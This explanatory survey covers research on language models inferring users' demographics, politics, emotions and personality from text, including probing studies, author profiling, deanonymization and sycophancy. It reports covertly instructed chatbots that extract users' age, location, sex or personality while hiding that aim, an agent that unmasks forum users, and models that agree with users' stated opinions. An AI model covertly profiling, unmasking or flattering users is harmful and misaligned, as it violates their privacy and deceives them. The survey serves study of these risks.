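# How well language models infer a user's emotions, politics, vulnerabilities and personality from conversation, and whether this can be read or restricted

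## What it means for a model to infer something about its user

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people who use them reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. User inference means drawing conclusions about a person from what they type, such as how old they are, how they vote, what their personality is like, and whether they are angry or in trouble. Some of these conclusions are useful, since a physics graduate and an eight-year-old need different explanations of gravity. Others concern things the person would rather keep private, or bias the advice they get.

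Suppose someone pastes a draft email to a bus company into a chatbot and types: "can u make this less rude lol. third time this week the 38 just didnt turn up. this is what happens when you sell off the buses." The chatbot returns a calmer version, and the person replies, "hm no, put the rude bit back."

The person has said nothing about their age, mood or politics, but most readers would still guess that they are under 35, irritated and on the left. Age, mood and political leaning are user attributes, meaning facts about a user that might be inferred. An attribute that lasts, such as political leaning, is a trait, and one that passes, such as irritation, is a state. If the person had typed "I'm 24", their age would be a disclosure. Here the guesses about age and politics are inferences, and they could be wrong, since retired people also write "lol" and many conservatives have waited for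 the 38.

Three separate questions hang on a guess like "under 35". Is it correct? Does the model hold it, in the sense that something about the writer's age is present in the model's internal computation while it edits the email? And does it change the answer, so that the same complaint in an older person's prose would have come back edited differently? The answers can come apart. A model could carry the belief that the writer is 25 when the writer is 61, and edit the email exactly as it would for anyone. It could also give the right age when a researcher asks for one, having computed nothing about age until the question arrived. ("Belief" is shorthand here for information that a model carries and can act on.)

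Experiments usually test one of these and leave the others open. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested correctness by giving GPT-3.5, now an old model, essays from dating profiles and asking whether the author was male or female. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to extract what the model had inferred about the user, whether or not it was correct. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) supplied the user's identity, mostly through an email address and a short note, and compared how models behaved. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude reported 5 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just predicted. Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials, so reading that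 reasoning is not enough to tell whether an answer depends on the user, and researchers have to compare answers.

### What "inside the model" refers to

A model consists of a stack of layers. Each word or word-piece enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer recomputes the list using the text before it. These lists are the model's activations; in the three models that Holmov and colleagues examined, each list has 4,096 entries. No entry is labelled "age", but a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "under 35" if the total passes some threshold. If the probe works on conversations it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in an easily read form. A standard criticism of probes is that this doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers also try steering, in which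 they change the activations while the model runs and check whether its answers change. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues did both with several openly downloadable chatbots. They found readable information about the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, which they called a "User Model", and evidence that it helps to determine the replies.

### Why a text predictor would track the writer

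Nobody sets out to teach a language model to profile people. The reason it might learn to do so anyway lies in the arithmetic of prediction. The probability of the next word is a weighted average over the kinds of people who could be writing:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | writer, text) × P(writer | text)

Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to the writer being annoyed and 20% to the writer being cheerful. Suppose also that after "the 38 just didnt turn up", annoyed writers go on to complain 90% of the time and cheerful ones 30%. The probability of a complaint is then 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. If the writer does complain, the probability that they are annoyed rises to 0.72 / 0.78, or 92%, and the model uses this new figure for its next prediction. Developers train the model to predict well, and it predicts better when it has a better idea of who is writing.

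In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a very small version of this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its writers believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and a third type believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one unnamed writer. Andreas trained a small neural network solely to predict the text of 10,000 of these articles. Five tokens into an article, a linear probe on the network's activations identified the writer's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network therefore represented the writer's type and used it to produce text. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit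 whose value separated good ratings from bad with 92% accuracy.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after each symbol. The researchers recovered those probabilities from the networks' activations using ordinary linear regression, including distinctions that made no difference to predicting the next symbol.

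This is not a guarantee. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-word predictor can exist whose final stage receives no such set of beliefs. The two results are compatible, because in one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the beliefs were missing from the last layer and appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. A probe of the last layer alone would have missed them. A process with a handful of hidden states is also much simpler than a person in conversation.

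After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train a chatbot on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes it, labellers compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers then train the chatbot to score well with it. If labellers prefer answers that match their own opinions, a chatbot that can infer the reader's opinions will score better. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of this preference from an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of the preferred answer.

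Newer work makes this popular reason look weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences and found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreeing was right. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in only 4 of 9 comparisons. In one of their tests, the user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The models took the user's side 71 to 72% of the time even before instruction or preference training.

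That last figure is roughly what we would expect if the model were tracking the writer, since a text that opens with a firm opinion tends to stick to it. Training on approval may add to the effect, but text prediction seems to explain more of it. Information about the user also matters after deployment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points.

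### What counts as the right answer

A researcher needs a reference to judge whether a guess is correct. Researchers usually call this reference ground truth, though it is often less reliable than the name suggests. It has to represent whatever the researcher wants to predict, a requirement that *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* discusses as construct validity.

A user's own report is about as good a reference as anyone will get for age or voting, but it is less reliable for inner conditions. People misremember, and they present themselves as they would like to appear. *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* identifies both biases as weaknesses of questionnaires and public declarations. Still, the bus passenger is the best available source on what he or she felt.

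Many emotion studies have annotators label a text, then score the model on how well it agrees with them. This tests whether the model reads a message as bystanders would, but not whether it identifies what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in their own social media posts, then showed the posts to other people and to language models. Neither the other people nor the models matched the writers' labels well. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar mismatch in customer-service dialogues. Annotators labelled some messages neutral when the writers had reported annoyance, and saw gratitude that the writers had not reported, possibly because the messages contained the words "thank you".

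For depression and similar conditions, the strongest reference is a clinical interview. Since interviews are expensive, researchers often substitute a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions and a total score from 0 to 27. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of 44,503 people in which a cutoff of 10 correctly identified 85% of those whom an interviewer would diagnose and correctly cleared 85% of the rest. At that error rate, when few of the people screened are ill, many of the people it flags will not be ill. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018) noted in a symposium abstract on the PHQ-9 that fully scripted interviews may be more consistent but less valid than those in which a clinician can probe. Some studies instead count a person as depressed for belonging to a depression forum or for posting "I have depression". *Measuring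 Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) warns that such signals perform poorly when checked against outside evidence.

The fourth kind of reference is the model's own belief. Holmov and colleagues measured it by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation and averaging its answer probabilities across shuffled orderings of the options. Other researchers infer the belief from how the model answers later questions. A researcher can use this reference to check whether a probe reads the model's belief correctly, regardless of whether that belief is true of the user.

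### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and it can mislead. If 75 of 100 users lean left and 25 lean right, a program that always answers "left" is 75% accurate without reading any of their conversations. The score from always guessing the most common group is called the majority baseline. A model that is also 75% accurate on these users has only matched that baseline, so its accuracy doesn't show that it can infer their politics.

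A program with 75% accuracy may still have inferred something about its users. Suppose a second program labels 30 users as right-leaning and is correct about 15 of them. It also labels 60 of the 75 left-leaning users correctly, so it is right about 75 of the 100 users, and its accuracy is also 75%. Other measures distinguish the two programs. Recall is the share of a group that the program finds. The second program finds 15 of the 25 right-leaning users, or 60%, while the program that never reads finds none. Precision is the share of its "right-leaning" labels that are correct, which is 50% for the second program. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low (twice their product, divided by their sum). The second program's F1 is 0.55.

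In *Language Models Model Us*, GPT-3.5 guessed gender with 86% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline. Its accuracy for sexual orientation was 67%, lower than the 93% it would have scored by answering "straight" every time. In the emotion study by Li and colleagues, models had the same precision as human annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race (0.38, averaged over emotions), so they were wrong just as often when they named an emotion. But the models found more of the emotions the writers had reported, with a recall of 0.50 against the humans' 0.29.

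Personality scores lie on a scale, so researchers mostly report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the model's scores rise in an exact straight line with the users' own scores, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation between them. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the two sets of scores have in common, so at a correlation of 0.3 they share 9%. A model that rates every user one point too extraverted can still have a correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't measure constant error.

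### How much is lasting, and how much was stated

A model that has only one conversation with a person sees them in only one mood. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of John, a student who writes one panicked email asking for help and one cheerful one, though his personality hasn't changed. To measure this kind of variation, the researchers took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different community, and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as though it were the author. About 74% of the variation in the results was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people.

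The 74% is best read as an upper limit on the role of states, because the calculation counts measurement error as state. That error may be large. The team scored every post by two methods, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.06 on average for any single dimension, though they agreed much better on the overall shape of a profile. Harry and colleagues argue that noise would not give such similar results across all 26 dimensions. But a shared fault in the scoring could also produce that similarity, and it is odd for extraversion and a taste for gambling to be equally stable.

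A model may infer different states when it processes the same recording more than once, and those differences are not evidence about the speaker. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, ran the same call-centre recordings through three models several times, and only 31 of 213 measures of the caller's state met their reliability criteria.

The line between disclosure and inference is blurry in practice, and ChatGPT's memory feature is a case where the two are easily confused. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved on 80 users. The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the notes, and 52% contained something psychological, such as a fear of failure. But saving a note unasked doesn't require inference, and 84% of the notes rested directly on what the user had said. Most of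 them recorded things users had disclosed but had perhaps not expected ChatGPT to keep.

A test of inference therefore has to remove words that directly reveal the trait. *Language Models Model Us* dropped every profile containing words that revealed the author's gender, and accuracy on gender fell from 90% to 88%. On student essays about set topics, where writers have less reason to describe themselves, accuracy was still 80%.

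## Profiling authors from written text: demographics and politics

Author profiling means predicting an author's attributes from their writing. Researchers profiled bloggers and Twitter users long before ChatGPT, and much of the evidence on how well language models infer demographics still comes from such public writing. Public writing is an easier test than a conversation because it can provide much more text. A Reddit user may leave a hundred comments over several years, whereas the person with the bus complaint typed a few lines.

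### Counting words

Early methods counted words. The psychologist James Pennebaker studied how writing style varies with age, gender and personality, and researchers paid particular attention to function words such as "the", "of" and "I", which people use whatever they are writing about. Others counted categories of words. A popular program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, measures how much of a text falls into each of 64 categories, such as religion, family or anxiety, which its makers drew up by hand from psychological theory. Shlomo Argamon and colleagues used function words and parts of speech to predict whether a man or a woman had written a formal English text, and were right about 80% of the time.

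Blogs then supplied far more text, along with its writers' ages. Schler, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, analysed close to 300 million words and found differences in style and content large enough to predict a blogger's age and gender. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, in *Mining the Blogosphere*, wrote that older and younger bloggers, and men and women, differed mainly in how far their writing was directed outward or inward.

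The blogs are still available to researchers. According to *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, the bloggers are aged 13 to 17, 23 to 27, or 33 to 47. The gaps between these groups make age easier to predict than it would be in life, because a classifier is never tested on the people closest to the boundaries. Teenagers wrote 8,240 of the 19,320 blogs, so the majority baseline for age is 43%.

From 2013 a yearly competition called PAN gave research teams the same labelled texts, mostly tweets, and compared their predictions, usually of gender and age. The best systems reached 80 to 85% accuracy for gender on English tweets, according to *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Meanwhile, "open-vocabulary" studies of social media used a program to find which words mattered instead of choosing them in advance. *Developing Age and Gender Predictive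 Lexica over Social Media* (Sap, Park and colleagues, 2014) did this with Facebook posts, blogs and tweets, and published the resulting word lists with a numerical weight for each word.

### From a text to a prediction, and where it goes wrong

A word list of this kind turns a text into an age with a short sum. The researcher first collects texts from people whose ages are on record and calculates what share of each person's words is "lol", what share is "daughter", and so on through the vocabulary. A regression then picks one weight per word, so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the recorded ages:

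predicted age = starting value + Σ weight(word) × share(word)

Suppose the starting value is 30, "lol" has a weight of −200 and "daughter" has a weight of +400. A new author writes 200 words, of which four are "lol" (2%) and one is "daughter" (0.5%). The prediction is 30 − 4 + 2, or 28. A real list has many more words, but the arithmetic is the same. Finally, the researcher tests the predictions on people whose texts were not used to set the weights.

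This procedure doesn't separate how people write from what they write about. If the teenagers in the training data often mention homework, "homework" gets a large negative weight, and the model will predict that a 45-year-old teacher who writes about marking homework is a teenager. Testing on authors from the same website as the training authors won't reveal the problem, because most of the people who mention homework there are teenagers too.

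*Bleaching Text* (2018) notes that the best gender classifiers of the time relied chiefly on particular words, and that their accuracy fell when the kind of text changed. *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (2019) describes an Italian competition to predict gender in children's writing, tweets, YouTube comments, news and diaries. Accuracy ranged from 64% on children's writing down to 51% on YouTube comments, which is about chance. In a similar Russian competition, accuracy ranged from 65% to 93% depending on the type of text, but the endings of Russian verbs and adjectives can reveal the speaker's gender.

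Research on authorship identification, which asks who wrote a text, has measured the confusion between topic and style more directly. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which a full set of style measures could also classify texts by topic with 79.5% accuracy. When the experimenters kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, topic classification fell to chance, while accuracy at identifying authors fell from 96% to 93%. So style alone can carry a lot of information, but nothing makes a classifier rely on it when topic words are also available. Researchers can train a classifier to rely more on style. In *Separating Style from Substance*, Fincke and Boschee (2024) selected and ordered their training examples so that topic was less help in deciding whether two documents had the same author, and their results across genres improved by a relative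 63%.

For profiling, though, topic is also useful evidence, since teenagers write about homework more than pensioners do. Relying on it becomes a mistake when the link between topic and attribute is different in the new texts. A classifier trained on blogs, for example, could infer very little from an email to a bus company.

### Asking a model that nobody trained for the task

Researchers can ask a language model to infer an attribute without first collecting the labelled authors that word-counting methods need for every attribute, and often for every kind of text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, put a person's comments into a fixed prompt and asked for three ranked guesses for each attribute, with reasons. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, because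 drivers there make a manoeuvre of that name. A word-counting classifier could do this only if its training data included enough people from Melbourne writing about hook turns. On the 2018 PAN data, GPT-4 beat every earlier system by a wide margin.

Their main test used 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from 381 subreddits (topic forums) that the researchers considered likely to contain personal information. They had no access to the users' real details, so they spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves and recording whatever they could infer about eight attributes. They scored each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and for how hard it had been to infer, and kept the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

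GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Smaller models did worse, with Llama 2 reaching 51% at 7 billion parameters and 66% at 70 billion. Because Reddit comments from those years could have been in the models' training data, the researchers checked for memorised text and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. They estimated that a model cost 1/100 as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

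GPT-4's accuracy varied a good deal by attribute, as did the number of people with a usable label:

| Attribute | Profiles with a usable label, out of 520 | GPT-4, first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

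The headline accuracy of 85.5% covers about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people), those that a human reader could infer with reasonable confidence. The rest have no answer to score against, and GPT-4 would probably do much worse on them, since the comments gave careful readers so little to go on. Many of the labels were also easy. The researchers placed 74% of their original 1,184 labels in the two lowest levels of difficulty. At the lowest level the text often states the attribute outright, so part of the 85.5% comes from reading what people disclosed.

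Another problem is that the Reddit labels are themselves guesses. If a woman writes about repairing trucks and both the labeller and GPT-4 take her for a man, GPT-4 is marked correct. *Language Models Model Us* avoided this by using what people had entered in their own dating profiles, and its figures for gender and age are lower. GPT-3.5 scored 86% for gender, compared with GPT-4's 98% on Reddit. For age, split at about 30, it scored only 66% against a majority baseline of 53%. It did better on ethnicity, with 82% against a baseline of 60%, and on education, with 79% against 56%. The education score was higher than GPT-4's 68% on Reddit. GPT-3.5 is the weaker model, but a brief trial with a version of GPT-4 showed no clear improvement. The choice of labels probably explains much of the gap in gender accuracy, although dating essays and Reddit comments are different kinds of text.

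The result of Staab and colleagues is still important, because GPT-4 had only the comments, while the human labellers could also see which subreddit each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The labellers needed the subreddit's name for 51 of their labels, and GPT-4 got many of these right without it. When a patient stranger could work something out about a Reddit user, GPT-4 usually could too, and at a far lower cost, which is worrying if the stranger wants to profile a million people.

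Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot designed to draw out private facts. They gave GPT-4 a public task, to be an engaging conversation partner, and a hidden one, to find out the user's location, age and sex. In each round, the model wrote a private summary of what it had inferred, planned its next move, and then produced a friendly message. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 also played the users, working from invented profiles and instructions not to reveal the private facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 such users, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Accuracy was 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing sex at random. It is hard to tell how well the chatbot would do with real people, who may be more guarded than the simulated users or much less so.

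### Invented Reddit users

Staab and colleagues didn't publish their Reddit data. They released 525 synthetic examples instead, but these fell short of real forum comments in setting and style, and the PAN data covered little beyond gender and age. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute called SynthPAI. They had GPT-4 write 300 personal profiles covering the same eight attributes, then set up language-model agents to play these people in 103 simulated comment threads. Each agent decided from its profile whether a topic would interest that person, and replied to other agents' comments. The researchers instructed the agents to write in a way that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes.

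SynthPAI contains 7,823 synthetic comments. GPT-4 tagged what a reader could infer from each one, and a human checked all the tags, removing poor ones and adding some that the model had missed. People who tried to distinguish the comments from real ones barely beat random guessing. The researchers tested 18 language models on SynthPAI and reached the same conclusions as the earlier study of real profiles.

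SynthPAI is useful for comparing models or testing defences without harming anyone's privacy, but I would not use it to estimate how exposed real people are.

GPT-4 based each character's writing style on how a person with that profile would be likely to write, so the data include its stereotypes about, say, 60-year-old nurses, which another language model can recover. The researchers also kept only the labels that matched the profile, 1,110 of a possible 2,400, which again favours cases that are easy to guess. Even so, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of only around 50% for openly downloadable models on synthetic comments, including SynthPAI, with no defence applied.

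Results on other kinds of writing are mixed. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), which found that models struggle to infer demographics from real chats, reviews several of these results. It cites work by Alexander and colleagues (2026) on gender cues in academic recommendation letters as evidence that specially trained models can beat chance. It also cites a 2025 study of essay scoring by Kaixun Yang and colleagues, in which a language model had more trouble with students' demographics and recognised English proficiency better than gender. *Language Models Model Us*, however, obtained 80% accuracy for gender on student essays, so good results on one set of essays evidently don't guarantee good results on another.

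### From attributes to a name

A few attributes can be enough to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind an account from its posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts into a profile and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search then tried to find the person. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

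The researchers also built a more controlled version that matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. The program extracted clues from the posts, searched for profiles with similar clues, reasoned about the best candidates and gave a confidence score, so it could abstain when the score was low. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method adapted to the task. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step, since search alone found 4.4%.

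These users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they were probably easier to find than most. In a harder test, the program had to link the same person's comments across different film forums on Reddit, and it found only 2.8% of the matches at 99% precision. The agent had some success with people whose identities were meant to be private. In partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, published by Anthropic, it appears to have identified nine of the 33 who discussed their past research, though the team had to judge these matches by hand. The researchers think the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but hiring an investigator for every anonymous account would be far too expensive.

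Models can sometimes name a writer without any search, apparently from the writing alone. *Language Models Model Us* mentions that GPT-4's base model, the version before chatbot training, named the essayist Gwern with 92% confidence from a 300-word comment. *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography that is still being expanded, lists several similar reports from 2026 about Claude Opus 4.7, as well as an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper whose title says that 150 words are enough to identify her. These are anecdotes about people who have published a lot under their own names, and people whom the model fails to recognise have less reason to write about it. The models may also have relied on topic rather than style, because a well-known writer's favourite subjects can be as distinctive as their prose.

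### Political leaning

Studies of political leaning have reported very different accuracies. *Twitter and Polls* (2014) contrasts one that reached 95% with another that barely reached 65%. Much of the difference is due to whose politics the researchers tried to predict.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out that earlier studies found their liberals and conservatives by looking for people who announced their politics, for instance by joining public lists of party supporters or retweeting partisan hashtags. These people are easy to find, but the paper cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of people clearly state their political preference online, and those who do are likely to be activists. They post about politics a lot, which makes them easier to classify. Studies that took only liberals and conservatives also left out everyone in the middle.

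The researchers therefore recruited 3,938 American Twitter users through a survey company and asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They set aside 399 who answered "apathetic" or "other" and analysed up to 3,200 tweets from each of the rest. Very conservative users wrote more about religion and family. After adjusting for age and gender, a cluster of words including "god", "pray" and "blessed" had a correlation of 0.25 with being very conservative rather than very liberal. Between moderate conservatives and moderate liberals, the correlation was 0.11, which means the shared variation fell from about 6% to about 1%. Moderates differed from the two extremes largely in using fewer political words, so a classifier may be able to detect that someone isn't very political but be poor at identifying which side they are on.

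*Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) found something similar among members of a Reddit forum for political jokes. When centrists were among the possible answers, its best text classifier of economic views got 49% right, against a baseline of 35%. Political classifiers also confuse topic with political views. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) trained a classifier to recognise supporters of Polish parties. Its F1 was 0.65, but at most 0.48 on a topic missing from the training data and 0.35 on tweets by professional politicians.

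Language models don't need a political training set, so they might do better when people are writing about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They also sampled 1,000 Reddit users from a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one, choosing people whose comments there got more upvotes than downvotes on average. For the Reddit users, the models had to guess each person's party from comments made outside those two forums.

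The models had only a slight advantage when given a single text. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the two parties, was 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, where random guessing would score 0.5. The best conventional classifiers, which did have training data, scored 0.61 and 0.58. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.62 on Debate.org and 0.53 on Reddit, where it did worse than the best conventional classifier.

Combining many texts by the same person helped much more. The models rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and these ratings were informative. GPT-4o was close to chance at its lowest confidence and above 0.8 at its highest. Lee and colleagues took a majority vote among each user's most confident guesses. Using only texts outside the politics category, GPT-4o then reached 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, not far below its 0.75 and 0.83 with political texts. The Reddit users had each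 written in about 23 forums on average, including political ones, so there were many guesses to choose from. Someone's first message to a chatbot is more like the single-text case.

Some of this material is also only loosely "not about politics", because the researchers sorted texts by the category of the debate or forum. An argument about abortion could count as health, and one about the minimum wage as economics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o did nearly as well with religion (0.74) as with politics, and worse with sports, music, fashion and films. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy stayed strong when they removed texts with explicit political content. Some of the useful words were cultural, such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift". But GPT-4o was also confident about texts containing words like "abortion", which both parties used about equally often, so it must have used more than word frequencies,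 presumably what people said about abortion.

The objection that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues raised in 2017 also applies here. Everyone in the test had either declared a party on a debating website or won approval in a partisan forum, and Lee and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for the wider public. The models also had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic", so they would have assigned a party even to a user who supported neither.

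## Personality: experiments with people who talk to a chatbot

Studies of personality use questionnaire scores as ground truth. Because those scores contain errors, even a perfect model would appear to make some mistakes.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most of these studies use the Big Five traits: openness (being curious and imaginative), conscientiousness (being organised and responsible), extraversion (being outgoing and energetic), agreeableness (being considerate and trusting) and neuroticism (getting worried or upset easily).

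People fill in the questionnaires by rating how well each statement describes them, usually from 1 to 5. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reproduces a standard set of statements, in which "Am the life of the party" counts towards extraversion and "Don't talk a lot" counts against it, so a rating of 2 on the latter is scored as 4. The score for a trait is the average over its statements.

Any single rating depends partly on chance, because people misread statements, hesitate between 3 and 4, or are having a bad day. Averaging over many statements cancels out much of this error. The BFI-2 questionnaire has 60 statements, or 12 per trait, and the IPIP-50 has 10 per trait. The BFI-10, which researchers use when time is short, has only two per trait.

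Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest being error. If the errors are random, they reduce every correlation with the questionnaire in the same way:

correlation with the score = correlation with the true trait × √reliability

A model that knew everyone's true trait would therefore reach a correlation of only √reliability. Researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements about one trait. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, used the BFI-2 and found alphas of 0.82 to 0.89, so a perfect model could have reached 0.91 to 0.94. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used the BFI-10 and found alphas of 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness,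 so a perfect model could have reached about 0.66 and 0.83.

Errors aren't always random, though. If someone talks to a chatbot and fills in the questionnaire in the same sitting, a gloomy mood may affect both. That raises the correlation between the model's estimates and the questionnaire scores, but the model has detected a temporary mood rather than a lasting trait.

### Correlations from ordinary text

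Before chatbots, researchers trained a separate model to infer personality, using texts from people who had taken a questionnaire, much as they did for age and gender. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical result from 2022, when a model trained on answers to job interview questions achieved an average correlation of 0.37.

General-purpose language models came fairly close without any such training. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and obtained correlations of around 0.3. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes a similar test of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook activity. Averaged over both models and both years, the correlations ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism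 to 0.31 for openness, even after correcting for the questionnaire's measurement error. A correlation between 0.2 and 0.4 is thus about normal for text that people wrote for some other purpose, and corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in personality scores.

### One model, three sets of instructions

Unlike a program that reads old Facebook posts, a chatbot can ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, measured how much this helps. They recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 566 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

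Each participant talked to one of three chatbots, chosen at random. All three ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their hidden instructions:

- The "assessment" chatbot had to hold a natural conversation, work out the user's Big Five traits and never reveal that it was doing so.
- The "acquaintance" chatbot had to get to know the user and get a sense of their character, as if meeting them for the first time.
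- The "assistant" chatbot had only the sentence "You are a helpful assistant."

The researchers also varied the instructions, asking half of the participants to talk as they would with someone they had just met and the other half to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT. After 15 turns, everyone filled in the BFI-2. GPT-4 then rated each user on each trait three times from the transcript, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

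The mean correlation with the questionnaire was 0.443 for the assessment chatbot, 0.218 for the acquaintance chatbot and 0.117 for the assistant. The same model scored every transcript with the same prompt, so these large differences must come from the content of the conversations. The participants' instructions mattered much less. For the acquaintance chatbot, for example, the mean was 0.248 when they made conversation and 0.188 when they used it freely, which was not a significant difference.

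These are the correlations for the participants who used the chatbots freely:

| Trait | Assessment | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Mean | 0.448 | 0.188 | 0.109 |

The last column comes closest to ordinary use, and its correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.109 means that GPT-4's ratings and the questionnaire scores shared about 1% of their variation. Only agreeableness and neuroticism passed the researchers' significance test, both narrowly. Each column is based on only about 90 people, so the individual figures are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the assistant's 0.19 on neuroticism runs from −0.02 to 0.39.

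The result may understate what real users reveal. The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot for 15 turns and didn't necessarily need anything from it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that someone asking for help with a divorce would probably reveal more. They also used a simple scoring prompt and regard their figures as a lower bound.

People rated the chatbot that covertly profiled them as more humanlike than the plain assistant, and its conversation as more natural (5.1 to 5.2 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale). The plain assistant scored higher only on the quality of its answers.

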